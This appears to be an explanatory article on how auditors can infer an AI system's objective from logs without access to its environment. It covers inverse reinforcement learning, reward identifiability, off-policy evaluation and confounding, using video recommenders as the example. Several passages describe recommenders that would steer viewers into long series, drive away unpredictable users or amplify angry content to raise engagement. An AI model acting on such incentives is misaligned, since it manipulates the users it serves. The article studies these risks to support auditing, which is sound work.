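# Auditing an AI system's objective from data alone, without access to its environment

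## What an AI system's objective is and what auditors are given

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against a law, a technical standard or the company's own claims, usually by people outside the company that made it. Some audits examine what a system does, such as whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men. Others examine its objective, roughly the outcome its choices serve. Objectives are harder to audit because no single output reveals them. The auditor has to infer the objective from what the company provides, which seldom includes a chance to run the system where it normally operates.

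A regulator might hold a year of recommendation logs from a large video platform and have to say whether the company built its recommender to maximise watch time or user satisfaction. Similar disputes have arisen over YouTube. The company says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction, but the Mozilla Foundation argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of well-being. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users, and the company appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

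Each row of the regulator's log describes one recommendation: the viewer's situation (past viewing, device, time of day), the videos that the system offered, and what followed, such as a click, forty minutes of viewing, a "like" or, rarely, a survey answer. A *log* is a stored record of inputs, actions and results. People often call a language model's log a transcript, and it may include the model's written reasoning. The *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses an action in each situation; the recommender's policy turns a viewer's situation into a ranked list of videos. The *environment* is everything outside the system that responds to its actions, which here means the viewers and the creators who make more of whatever the recommender promotes. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. Developers train a system to make that number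 large, or auditors assume that it acts to do so. One candidate reward for a recommendation is the number of minutes watched, and another is the rating that the viewer would give the video if asked.

These two candidates are hard to tell apart from the log. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video company Kuaishou attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5% of video views. Viewers answer fewer than 2% of those questions, so fewer than one view in ten thousand carries a direct statement of satisfaction. The answers mostly move with behaviour. Satisfied viewers show stronger behavioural signals than their own average, and dissatisfied viewers show weaker ones. Optimising for satisfaction can also lengthen viewing. *MTRec* (2025) reports a live test in which engineers added a term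 for inferred satisfaction to a recommender that had learned only from clicks, and average viewing time rose by about 7%. A regulator who saw watch time rise through the year would therefore have evidence that fits both candidates.

The two hypotheses also overlap. YouTube says it added watch time to its signals in 2012 and later turned to "valued watchtime", which reflects both watch time and satisfaction because it counts only the minutes people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. Since most viewers never fill in a survey, a second model predicts the missing answers.

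### Training objective, incentives and goal

The word "objective" covers several things that can differ. The *training objective* is the loss or reward that the developer used in training. It often differs from the developer's purpose. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a ranking model at Netflix, gives long-term member satisfaction as the aim. But long-term measures are noisy and slow to arrive, so the engineers train on proxies that estimate how strongly short-term engagement is associated with later outcomes, such as a member's return to the service. An auditor who read the training code would find these proxies but would have to judge separately how well they track satisfaction.

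*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally defines an incentive: a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. The paper's example is a recommender that maximises engagement and could do best by nudging people into a lengthy video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. The training objective does not specify this tactic, and the incentive for it depends on how viewers behave as well as on the objective. If viewers dropped dull series without regret, the same objective would not create that incentive.

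An objective can have effects that its formula does not show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an example from Facebook. Around 2017, an objective function in the News Feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The change amplified emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. An auditor who had the formula could have asked about the weight, but to predict its effect, they would also have needed to know which posts make people angry.

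A system may have an incentive without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, incentives that are "revealed" to the learner, and incentives that the learner pursues. An incentive is revealed if the learner would tend to pick up the behaviour it encourages, given enough capacity and training. For example, if some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the unpredictable ones away. A myopic algorithm, which weighs only immediate results, may never detect this incentive. A more far-sighted one may still fail to act on it, because learning which recommendations drive people away is too hard.

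The *goal* is what the trained system pursues, and it may also differ from the training objective. Suppose the platform trained its recommender only on survey ratings, but in the training data the satisfied viewers had nearly always watched for longer. The system might then have learned to select for viewing time. Nobody could tell the difference on the training data, but it would appear with a video that people watch to the end and regret.

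Here, "pursue" does not imply that a system has a mind. Carroll and colleagues use the related word "intent" when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they say this is not a claim about machine minds. They also cite a rough criterion from earlier work on agency, which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Applying that criterion requires varying how the world responds, but the regulator's year of logs contains only the responses that viewers actually gave.

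### Five types of claim

Asking "what is this system built to do?" mixes these questions together, so it helps to sort any answer by the type of claim it makes.

| Type | What the claim is about | Example for the video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Record claim | What people did or what happened, such as which reward the developer used or what the system output | "The engineers trained the March version on predicted survey ratings." |
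| Behaviour claim | How the system acts in situations like those in the records | "After one episode of a series, the system usually ranks the next episode first." |
| Counterfactual claim | How the system would act in situations that the records lack, or after the environment changes | "If the platform removed autoplay, the system would favour longer videos." |
| Incentive claim | Which behaviours the training objective rewards, given how the environment responds | "Training on watch time rewards steering people into long series." |
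| Goal claim | What the trained system itself pursues, which may differ from its training objective | "The system selects for minutes watched even where viewers regret them." |

The regulator's question can fall under several rows. If it is about which reward the company chose, it calls for a record claim, and a genuine training file could settle it quickly. If it is about what that reward encourages, the auditor needs evidence of how viewers behave as well as the file. If it is about what the finished recommender pursues, the file may even be misleading, as with the survey ratings above.

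A regulator can proceed without a goal claim. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It based its view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to information requests, published research and interviews with experts. It did not list running the service among its evidence. Some findings are close to record claims, such as the finding that TikTok's assessment disregarded how much time minors spend on the app at night. The statement that a stream of new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling is about how users respond, and the Commission cited scientific research for the link to compulsive behaviour.

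### What auditors receive

Auditors are given very different amounts of material. The least is a log, or a set of sample outputs that somebody else chose. New York City's rules for bias audits of automated hiring tools rely on this kind of material. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must use historical data, and may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Query access goes further by letting the auditor write inputs and see what the system returns. Deeper access adds the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour. Training records are a separate category that includes the data, the code, the reward and perhaps checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved at different stages of training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends the list to records of computing use, board minutes and staff interviews.

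*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for the kinds of access an auditor can have. With *black-box access*, an auditor can design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. *White-box access* is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the internal activity that an input produces), its gradients (how the output changes when the weights change), and the ability to train it further. *Grey-box access* is anything in between. *Outside-the-box access* is access to information about how the developer made and deployed the system, including source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead counts training data as part of white-box access. The 2024 division works better for questions about objectives, because weights and training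 records are evidence about different types of claim. An auditor who has only a log has less access than any of these levels provides, because they cannot give the system even one new input.

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so neither is enough to characterise the system that the company released. The trained model shows how that system behaves, but it contains little about the developers' reasons. How much access an audit should have is in dispute. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI models got the same access as any member of the public.

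### What is missing without the environment

None of these bundles amounts to *environment access*: the ability to run the system where its actions have their usual consequences, and to change that setting and watch the result. A little notation makes the gap exact. Write *s* for a viewer's situation, *a* for a recommendation and *s′* for the situation that follows. Two rules together produce every row of the log:

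- the policy, π(*a* | *s*), which is the probability that the system recommends *a* in situation *s*;
- the environment's response, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which is the probability that *s′* follows.

The log holds samples from both π and P, but only for recommendations the system made. An auditor with query access can examine π for any situation they can write down, but querying can't reveal P, because P is a fact about viewers. The weights may encode the system's estimate of P, but that estimate could be wrong.

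The first thing missing from the data is what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Suppose the recommender offered someone a crime documentary late one evening and they watched for forty minutes. The log does not show what they would have done if offered a language lesson instead, or how they would have felt about it the next morning. Viewers in similar situations may have been offered the lesson, and their responses provide some evidence. But to say that a policy maximises watch time is to say that the alternatives would have produced less of it, and most of those alternatives never happened.

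The other gap is what the system would do if the world changed. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that access to the trained model lets an auditor determine unambiguously how it would behave under different conditions. This holds for conditions the auditor can enter as inputs. But if the platform switched off autoplay, the auditor would have to guess what viewing histories people would then build up. Each recommendation also affects the situation in which the system makes the next one, so a small error early in a session can grow. If the live system keeps learning, as YouTube says its recommender does every day, a frozen copy also will not show what the original would learn from a changed audience.

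The regulator cannot change the recommendation rule and watch how real users respond, as researchers can on *WatchLens*, a video site they built for experiments. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a case study that compared two rules for choosing what to recommend beside a video, one favouring similar videos and the other diverse ones. Under the similarity rule, all four measures moved towards longer stays, with cumulative watch time changing the most. Under the diversity rule, people went back to the home feed more often but left the site at about the same rate. The researchers could attribute the difference to the rule because they had changed it themselves. Platforms run the same kind of comparison on their own users, and the 7% rise reported in *MTRec* came from one.

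Companies have several reasons to keep outsiders from running tests on their live platforms. Such tests may give users worse recommendations or harm them. According to Cen and Alur, concerns about trade secrets, privacy, security and limited resources restrict audit access in general. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that safeguards against leaks take up staff time, though they think companies could manage most of these problems with methods from other industries. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies also rarely permit research on deployed recommenders because the research might embarrass them.

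Sometimes the system that produced the data no longer exists. Companies replace models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they also change the filters, tools and routing around a model while leaving the model itself the same. Viewers and the catalogue change too. Even with full access to the platform today, the regulator would be testing a different recommender on a different audience from those in the first months of the log.

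## What recorded behaviour reveals about a reward function

A regulator who has only the recommender's log could try to infer a reward that would explain the recommender's choices. This method is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because in ordinary reinforcement learning the developer starts with the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated the problem formally and worked out the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal.

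Engineers can use inverse reinforcement learning to copy a skilled driver or pilot, and any reward that reproduces the skill is then good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that using it to understand the motives of an agent (anything that chooses actions) is more demanding, because the inferred reward has to match the real one. An audit also needs this match, because the auditor would use the resulting claim about the system's goal to predict what the system does once autoplay is gone or the audience changes.

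### Why one policy fits many rewards

Inferring reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into choices. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent always picks the best action, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write *R* for the list of rewards. Let *M* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and *N* the same table for some alternative action. With *I* for the identity matrix, *R* explains the policy exactly when, for every alternative action,

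(*M* − *N*)(*I* − γ*M*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

The term (*I* − γ*M*)⁻¹*R* is the discounted total reward that the agent collects from each state onwards. Multiplying it by *M* or *N* averages that total over the possible next states. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the chosen action lead to at least as high an average as the alternative.

A reward that is the same everywhere always passes, because all futures are then worth the same and the left-hand side is zero. Any behaviour is optimal under this reward, so a recommender with it could have produced the regulator's log or any other. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that watching the agent in more environments never rules out the constant reward. In practice, analysts set it aside by assuming the agent has some non-trivial reward.

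Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh compare the second operation to counting in cents instead of dollars. The ambiguity matters to an auditor when two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in the environment that produced the log but different best behaviour elsewhere. A reward is *identifiable* if enough data would fix it uniquely, and *partly identifiable* if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a set.

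### Two rewards that one log cannot separate

*Potential shaping* is a recipe for building such rewards. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward

*R′*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γE[Φ(*s′*)] − Φ(*s*),

where E averages over the states that may come next. The agent receives the discounted Φ of the state it enters and pays the Φ of the state it leaves. Along any path these payments cancel, except for the Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

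An example world has two states, A and B, and two buttons, "stay" and "switch". The reward *R* is 1 for each step the agent begins in B and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5 gives the reward *R′*.

| State and button | Leads to | *R* | *R′* | Leads to, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0 | B |
| A, switch | B | 0 | 4.5 | A |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 0.5 | B |
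| B, switch | A | 1 | −4 | A |

Under *R*, the best policy is to switch in A and stay in B. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from B and 9 from A, because reaching B takes one step. Pressing the wrong button once lowers the value by 0.9 in either state, from 9 to 8.1 in A and from 10 to 9.1 in B. Under *R′* the values are different (9 from A and 5 from B), but the best policy is the same and a wrong press again lowers the value by 0.9 in both states.

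An agent that sometimes makes mistakes would therefore produce the same log under either reward. One common model of such mistakes makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. If the *Q* values of the two buttons differ by 0.9, the agent presses the better button about 71% of the time, whether its reward is *R* or *R′*.

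The two agents behave differently if the buttons in A are swapped, so that "stay" leads to B and "switch" keeps the agent in A. The agent with reward *R* presses "stay" to reach B and remains there. The agent with reward *R′* presses "switch" in A for ever, because it collects 4.5 each time, which adds up to 45. If it starts in B, it accepts a loss of 4 to leave. The auditor could not have worked out which agent produced a log from the original environment, however long the log was.

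In the original environment, pressing "switch" in A and arriving in B always happened together, so the recorded behaviour cannot show which of the two the 4.5 rewards. If it rewards arriving, both agents still head for B after the swap, but if it rewards pressing the button, they behave differently from each other. Skalse and Abate cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping of the first kind, which attaches the reward to the move between states, preserves the best policies in every environment.

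One recommender system might be rewarded when viewers report satisfaction, while another might be rewarded earlier, when it steers viewers into a kind of series that usually leads them to report satisfaction. As long as those series keep satisfying viewers, the log may fit both systems equally well.

### How far a log narrows the set

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of fitting rewards for an agent that earns a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Such an agent tries every action now and then, so an endless log would reveal both its policy π and the environment's response P. Let λ be the size of the bonus and choose any function *v* that gives a number to each state. Then exactly one reward fits the policy and makes *v*(*s*) the total that the agent can expect from *s* onwards:

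*R*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The policy puts no limit on *v*. In the world of A and B, a reward consists of four numbers, and the policy supplies only two, because the probabilities of the two buttons in each state add up to 1. Two numbers remain free, one per state. An environment with a million states leaves a million free numbers, whatever the length of the log.

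Since the formula contains P, an auditor who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't write down the candidate rewards. The log may not supply all of P. If the agent in the two-state world never slipped, its log would show only "switch" in A and "stay" in B, so the auditor would not learn where the other two buttons lead or what the agent gave up by not pressing them. If the auditor guesses the missing probabilities wrongly, the inferred reward can have the wrong best policies. For the standard models of behaviour, Skalse and Abate prove this and also prove that assuming the wrong discount rate can have the same effect in any environment where actions affect what comes next.

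If an agent makes mistakes in the way the auditor's model of it assumes, all the reward functions that fit an unlimited record of its behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. An auditor could then tell which of two alternative recommender systems scores higher under the inferred reward function, on the platform as it was when the data was recorded. If the agent never makes mistakes, its behaviour provides less information, because the reward functions that fit it agree at most on which policies are best and may rank all the others differently.

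This agreement breaks down when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how much an agent with one of them could lose by following the other. If the transition probabilities change in even a single state, however slightly, the set of fitting rewards contains some that are as far apart as this measure allows. A fitting reward may give a huge positive value to one outcome of an action and a huge negative value to another, as long as they average out under the original probabilities. After a slight shift in those probabilities, they no longer do. So a reward can fit the log perfectly and still give the regulator no guarantee about the platform without autoplay.

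Extra assumptions can single out one reward function. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) traces a standard assumption to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar established the shaping ambiguity in 2002 for a mathematically equivalent model. Economists choose an *anchor action* in each state and fix its reward in advance. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst takes its cost as given. The policy, transition probabilities and discount rate then determine every other reward.

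Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. But an auditor who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment needs the anchor's value to be right. Suppose that, in the two-state world, the auditor declares "stay" to be worth 0 in both states. The only reward that fits then gives "switch" a value of 9 in A and −9 in B. The auditor would therefore expect the agent to stay in A after the swap, whereas an agent with reward *R* would move to B.

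An auditor could instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. This would rule out *R′*, which gives different rewards for the two buttons in A, but a platform might well reward the act of recommending something, such as a sponsored video. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on this assumption to try to separate a score into reward and potential. Kang finds that it succeeds only if, in addition, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. The method also compares recorded transitions with those that a new policy generates, so somebody has to run that policy in the environment or in a simulator.

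### What a second environment adds

Amin and Singh asked how much an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. They first assumed that the experimenter had unlimited control over what each action does. To find the state with the highest reward, the experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Each round halves the candidates, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 states. A similar search finds the state with the lowest reward. In every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

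On a video platform, an experimenter with this much power would have to dictate how viewers respond to each recommendation. Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic, and they also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of more than a thousand variants of the standard method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Moving the walls provides information that no single maze contains. In one of their illustrations, an agent always walks to a square *x*, sometimes passing through a square *y*. The agent stops at *y* only when new walls put *x* eleven steps away and *y* four, which shows that *y* has value and roughly how much.

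Cao and colleagues proved that agents' policies in two environments can determine their shared reward up to an added constant, if the environments' transition probabilities or discount rates differ in the right way. In the two-state world, adding the version with swapped buttons meets this condition, as does adding a version with the same buttons and γ lowered to 0.5. With the lower γ, the best policy is still the same under *R* and *R′*, so the behaviour of an agent that never slips would not distinguish them. But a wrong press lowers the total discounted reward by 0.5 under *R* and 2.5 under *R′*, so an agent that slips as described above would press the better button about 62% of the time under *R* and 92% under *R′*.

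These proofs assume exact knowledge of the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. An auditor may find some variation between environments in old records, for example if a platform removed autoplay in one country but not in another. But this variation helps only if the reward is the same in both countries and the system has learned a good policy for each. A recommender with frozen weights does not recalculate its policy when the audience changes, so its choices in a new country may reflect what it learned in the old one.

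### Agents that make mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the agent is good at getting its reward, or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. A recommender that keeps serving videos people regret might have a reward for minutes watched and pursue it well, or have a reward for satisfaction and be bad at predicting it.

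In the two-state world, an agent that switches in A and stays in B could be:

- a competent agent with a reward of 1 in B;
- an agent with a reward of −1 in B that always picks the worst action available;
- an agent that follows "switch in A, stay in B" as a fixed rule, whatever its reward.

Swapping the buttons might expose the fixed rule, because the agent would keep pressing "switch" in A, but it would not expose the perverse agent. Doing as badly as possible on −*R* is the same as doing as well as possible on *R* in every environment, so even Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter could not tell the perverse agent from one that maximises *R*.

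Armstrong and Mindermann proved that favouring the simplest combination of reward and planner does not rule out degenerate explanations of behaviour. An agent that picks the worst action takes hardly any more words to describe than one that picks the best, and an agent that follows a fixed rule needs no reward at all. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases is longer than any of these.

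Analysts usually respond by assuming that the agent is fairly rational, then asking how wrong that assumption can be before they infer the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate answer this for the standard models. An analyst who uses the exp(*Q*) model will still recover a reward function with the correct optimal policies as long as the real agent chooses the best actions more often than the others. To recover the full ranking of policies, the analyst can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally tolerates no error.

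Other researchers try to describe the mistakes more accurately. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward and that a better model reduces them. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, but had serious practical difficulties. An auditor of an AI system may have evidence from outside the log that isn't available for people, since training files can show which reward the developer used and tests can show how well the system earns it.

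Behaviour can fail to reveal a reward function even when the agent departs from the standard assumptions in a well-understood way. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount the future by some rule other than a fixed percentage per step. One example is an agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed horizon and none beyond it. Another is an agent that uses hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than the standard rule and can lead the agent to buy a gym membership and then prefer to go home instead of using it. The behaviour of such agents does not in general contain enough information to identify even the policy that is best under their reward function.

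### Inferring the objectives of language models

Language models might seem well suited to this method because an auditor with query access can collect almost any amount of output. An early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), treats a model's text as expert behaviour. It describes a maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward function under which the expert scores higher than any alternative policy. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) object that such methods usually return a single reward function without indicating how many others would fit the behaviour. They instead estimate a probability distribution over reward functions.

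Their experiment used open models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a copy of each model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward, so they knew the right answer in advance. The original model and its retrained copy then continued the same prompts, writing about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The method assumes that the reward for a text *o* is a weighted sum of numerical features, *R*(*o*) = θ·φ(*o*), which the researchers took from the model's own internal representation of the text. It treats the retrained copy's text *o*⁺ as preferable to the original's text *o*⁻ with probability

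σ(αθ·[φ(*o*⁺) − φ(*o*⁻)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is a fixed scale. The task is then to find which weights θ are plausible, given all the pairs.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the inferred reward picked out the retrained copy's text in 77% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. It would score a random non-toxic text higher than a random toxic one about 92% of the time. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 75% and 83%. Helpfulness, tested in a second experiment, proved harder than toxicity, and both models scored about 73% on pairs and 70% on single texts.

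Bou and colleagues also fed in the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous one had produced. This greatly narrowed the range of plausible weights compared with a single round, although accuracy on pairs stayed about the same (75.2% against 76.0%). When the researchers retrained the original model with the reward inferred in the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retraining with rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as retraining with the real classifier had.

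An auditor could use the uncertainty estimates to find texts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the spread of plausible rewards separated the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier that used only the outputs scored below 0.6.

The paper describes the method as a way to "verify what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", which is more than the experiments establish. The retraining test shows that the inferred reward can reproduce the effect of the original training on similar prompts. But different rewards with the same best policies in one environment could all pass such a test. The shrinking range covers only weighted sums of the chosen features, so it cannot reveal that the true reward lies outside that family. The paper lists this restriction among its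 limitations, along with the small models and the use of a classifier as ground truth.

The method also treats each reply as a complete episode, which removes the ambiguity from potential shaping because there is no future reward to confuse with the present one. This assumption may be reasonable for 20-token continuations, but an assistant's replies affect what the user asks next, and an auditor would want to know about those effects. The method needs matching outputs from the model before training, so an auditor could not apply it to a deployed model's transcripts alone.

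*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses outputs from several stages of training to identify objectives. It gives a language model responses to the same inputs from successive training iterations and prompts it to name distinct objectives that the training seems to favour, in terms an ordinary person can understand. One example is "Providing more detailed technical explanations". Each objective has to show a clear trend, but the trend may be for better or worse, so the list could include a side effect of training. The list supports a claim about how the model's behaviour changed, but the auditor would need the training records to find out which changes the developer rewarded.

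## What logs can show about situations they do not contain

An auditor who cannot pin down a recommender's reward may still be able to estimate what a different recommender would have achieved. Suppose the log records how many minutes people watched after each recommendation, and the regulator wants to know whether a policy with more language lessons would have kept them watching for longer. The regulator could use *off-policy evaluation*, which uses logs produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. If the estimate shows that a simple alternative would have produced far more watch time, the platform's recommender either has some other goal or pursues watch time badly.

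### Reweighting a log

The policy under evaluation is the *target policy*. The standard method gives more weight to the rows that this policy would have produced more often, and less weight to the others. Write *d*(*s*, *a*) for the share of its time that the target policy would spend taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *q*(*s*, *a*) for the share of the log that the same pair makes up. Each recorded reward then gets the *importance weight*

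*w*(*s*, *a*) = *d*(*s*, *a*) / *q*(*s*, *a*).

Suppose the log covers 1,000 viewers in similar situations. The recommender offered 900 of them a crime documentary, which they watched for 40 minutes on average, and offered the other 100 a language lesson, which they watched for 25. A target policy that offers each half the time has weights of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the documentary and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the lesson. The weighted average is 32.5 minutes, which is the average of 40 and 25, as expected for an even split.

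In a longer session, the auditor also has to work out *d*, because the target policy's early choices affect which situations come up later. One way is to estimate the transition probabilities from the log and use them to follow the target policy forward step by step.

All of this requires *q* to be above zero wherever *d* is above zero. *Coverage* is the extent to which a log contains the situations and actions a question is about. If the old recommender never offered a language lesson, the log contains no language lessons to reweight.

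### What thin coverage costs

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, measure the mismatch between a log and a target policy with the score

Ψ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)² / *q*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The score is 1 when the log matches the target policy exactly, and it rises as the log neglects pairs that the target visits. If the auditor can estimate the weights accurately enough, the mean squared error of the reweighted estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded sessions.

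Suppose a target policy splits its time evenly between two pairs, which make up 1% and 99% of the log. Then Ψ = 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 ≈ 25.3. In the error bound, 10,000 sessions from this log count for about as much as 400 from a log that matched the target. If the rare pair made up only 0.1% of the log, Ψ would be about 250, and the same 10,000 sessions would count for about as much as 40 from the matching log.

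An auditor could compensate for thin coverage by collecting a much longer log, but not for zero coverage, where Ψ is infinite, because further logs from the same policy will not contain the missing pair either. For example, an auditor learns no more from five years of a platform's logs than from one year about recommendations the platform never makes.

The auditor can still report a range for the target policy's average reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the log covers 80% of the target policy's time, and that the average reward in that 80% is 0.6. The covered part contributes 0.48 and the rest adds between 0 and 0.2, so the overall average is between 0.48 and 0.68. The auditor can conclude that the target policy beats a system scoring 0.4, but not that it beats one scoring 0.6. A longer log with the same coverage would still leave a range at least 0.2 wide. The range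 may well be wider, since the log doesn't show which situations follow an uncovered action, and the auditor may not know that the uncovered share is 20%.

### Filling the gaps with targeted trials

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose running a small number of extra trials. Their method, CAD, chooses the trial policy that minimizes Ψ for the logs and trials combined. Each trial starts where an ordinary session starts and must reach the missing situation through the environment's own responses, so CAD considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. The researchers ran it in three rounds and re-estimated the transition probabilities after each.

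The method was tested in three settings. Gridworld is a maze of 15 squares in which the logging policy mostly wandered on the left, while the target policy went around a wall to a goal on the right. In LunarLander, a spacecraft simulation, the target policy differed from the logging policy only near the ground, where it fired a side engine at random a fifth of the time. The third setting used nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with logs from human drivers and a trained driving policy as the target. The reward penalized leaving the road or overlapping another object.

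| Typical error of the estimate (root mean square) | Gridworld: 100 logged runs, 5 trials | LunarLander: 1,000 logged flights, 200 trials | Waymo: 1,000 logged scenes, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 3.0 | 11.0 | 0.038 |
| Logs plus partly or wholly random trials | 2.9 | 13.6 | 0.031 |
| Logs plus runs of the target policy | 0.86 | 7.4 | 0.023 |
| Logs plus CAD trials | 0.29 | 4.9 | 0.011 |

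The true value in Gridworld was about 3.0, and the estimate from logs alone was off by about that much. Using five times as many logged runs reduced the error only to 2.4, while five well-chosen trials reduced it far more. In LunarLander, the logs-only error was no lower with 5,000 flights than with 1,000. In Gridworld, CAD's lead over running the target policy shrank as the number of trials grew. With 500 Waymo scenes and 100 trials, running the target policy did slightly better than CAD, though the difference was within the sampling error.

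The trials require access to the environment, although the Waymo test instead used a simulator built on the recorded traffic. A regulator of a video platform would need either a comparable simulator of viewers or permission to experiment on real ones.

The method also requires a known reward. The log must contain a reward for every step, and the auditor must know how likely the target policy is to choose each action. The result measures how well the policy scores on that reward. A regulator could run the calculation once with minutes watched as the reward and once with survey ratings, and would learn how well the recommender does on each, but not which one it pursues.

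### Inputs missing from the log

Reweighting assumes that viewers who received different recommendations in the same recorded situation were otherwise alike. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this as the assumption of no unmeasured *confounder*, which is something that affects both the action and its result. Suppose the recommender used people's scrolling to detect whether they were in a hurry, and mostly gave short clips to those who were. If the log omits the scrolling data, it shows only the bottom row of this invented example.

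| Viewers | Satisfied with a documentary | Satisfied with a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with time to spare | 540 of 900 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| 1,000 in a hurry | 10 of 100 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All 2,000 | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Clips satisfy more people in both groups, yet in the log documentaries look more than twice as good. A regulator would conclude that showing everyone documentaries would raise satisfaction from 40% to 55%, when satisfaction would actually fall to 35%. A coverage check would not reveal the problem, because the log contains plenty of both kinds of video, and a longer log would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the effect of an action generally cannot be identified from such data without further assumptions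 or information.

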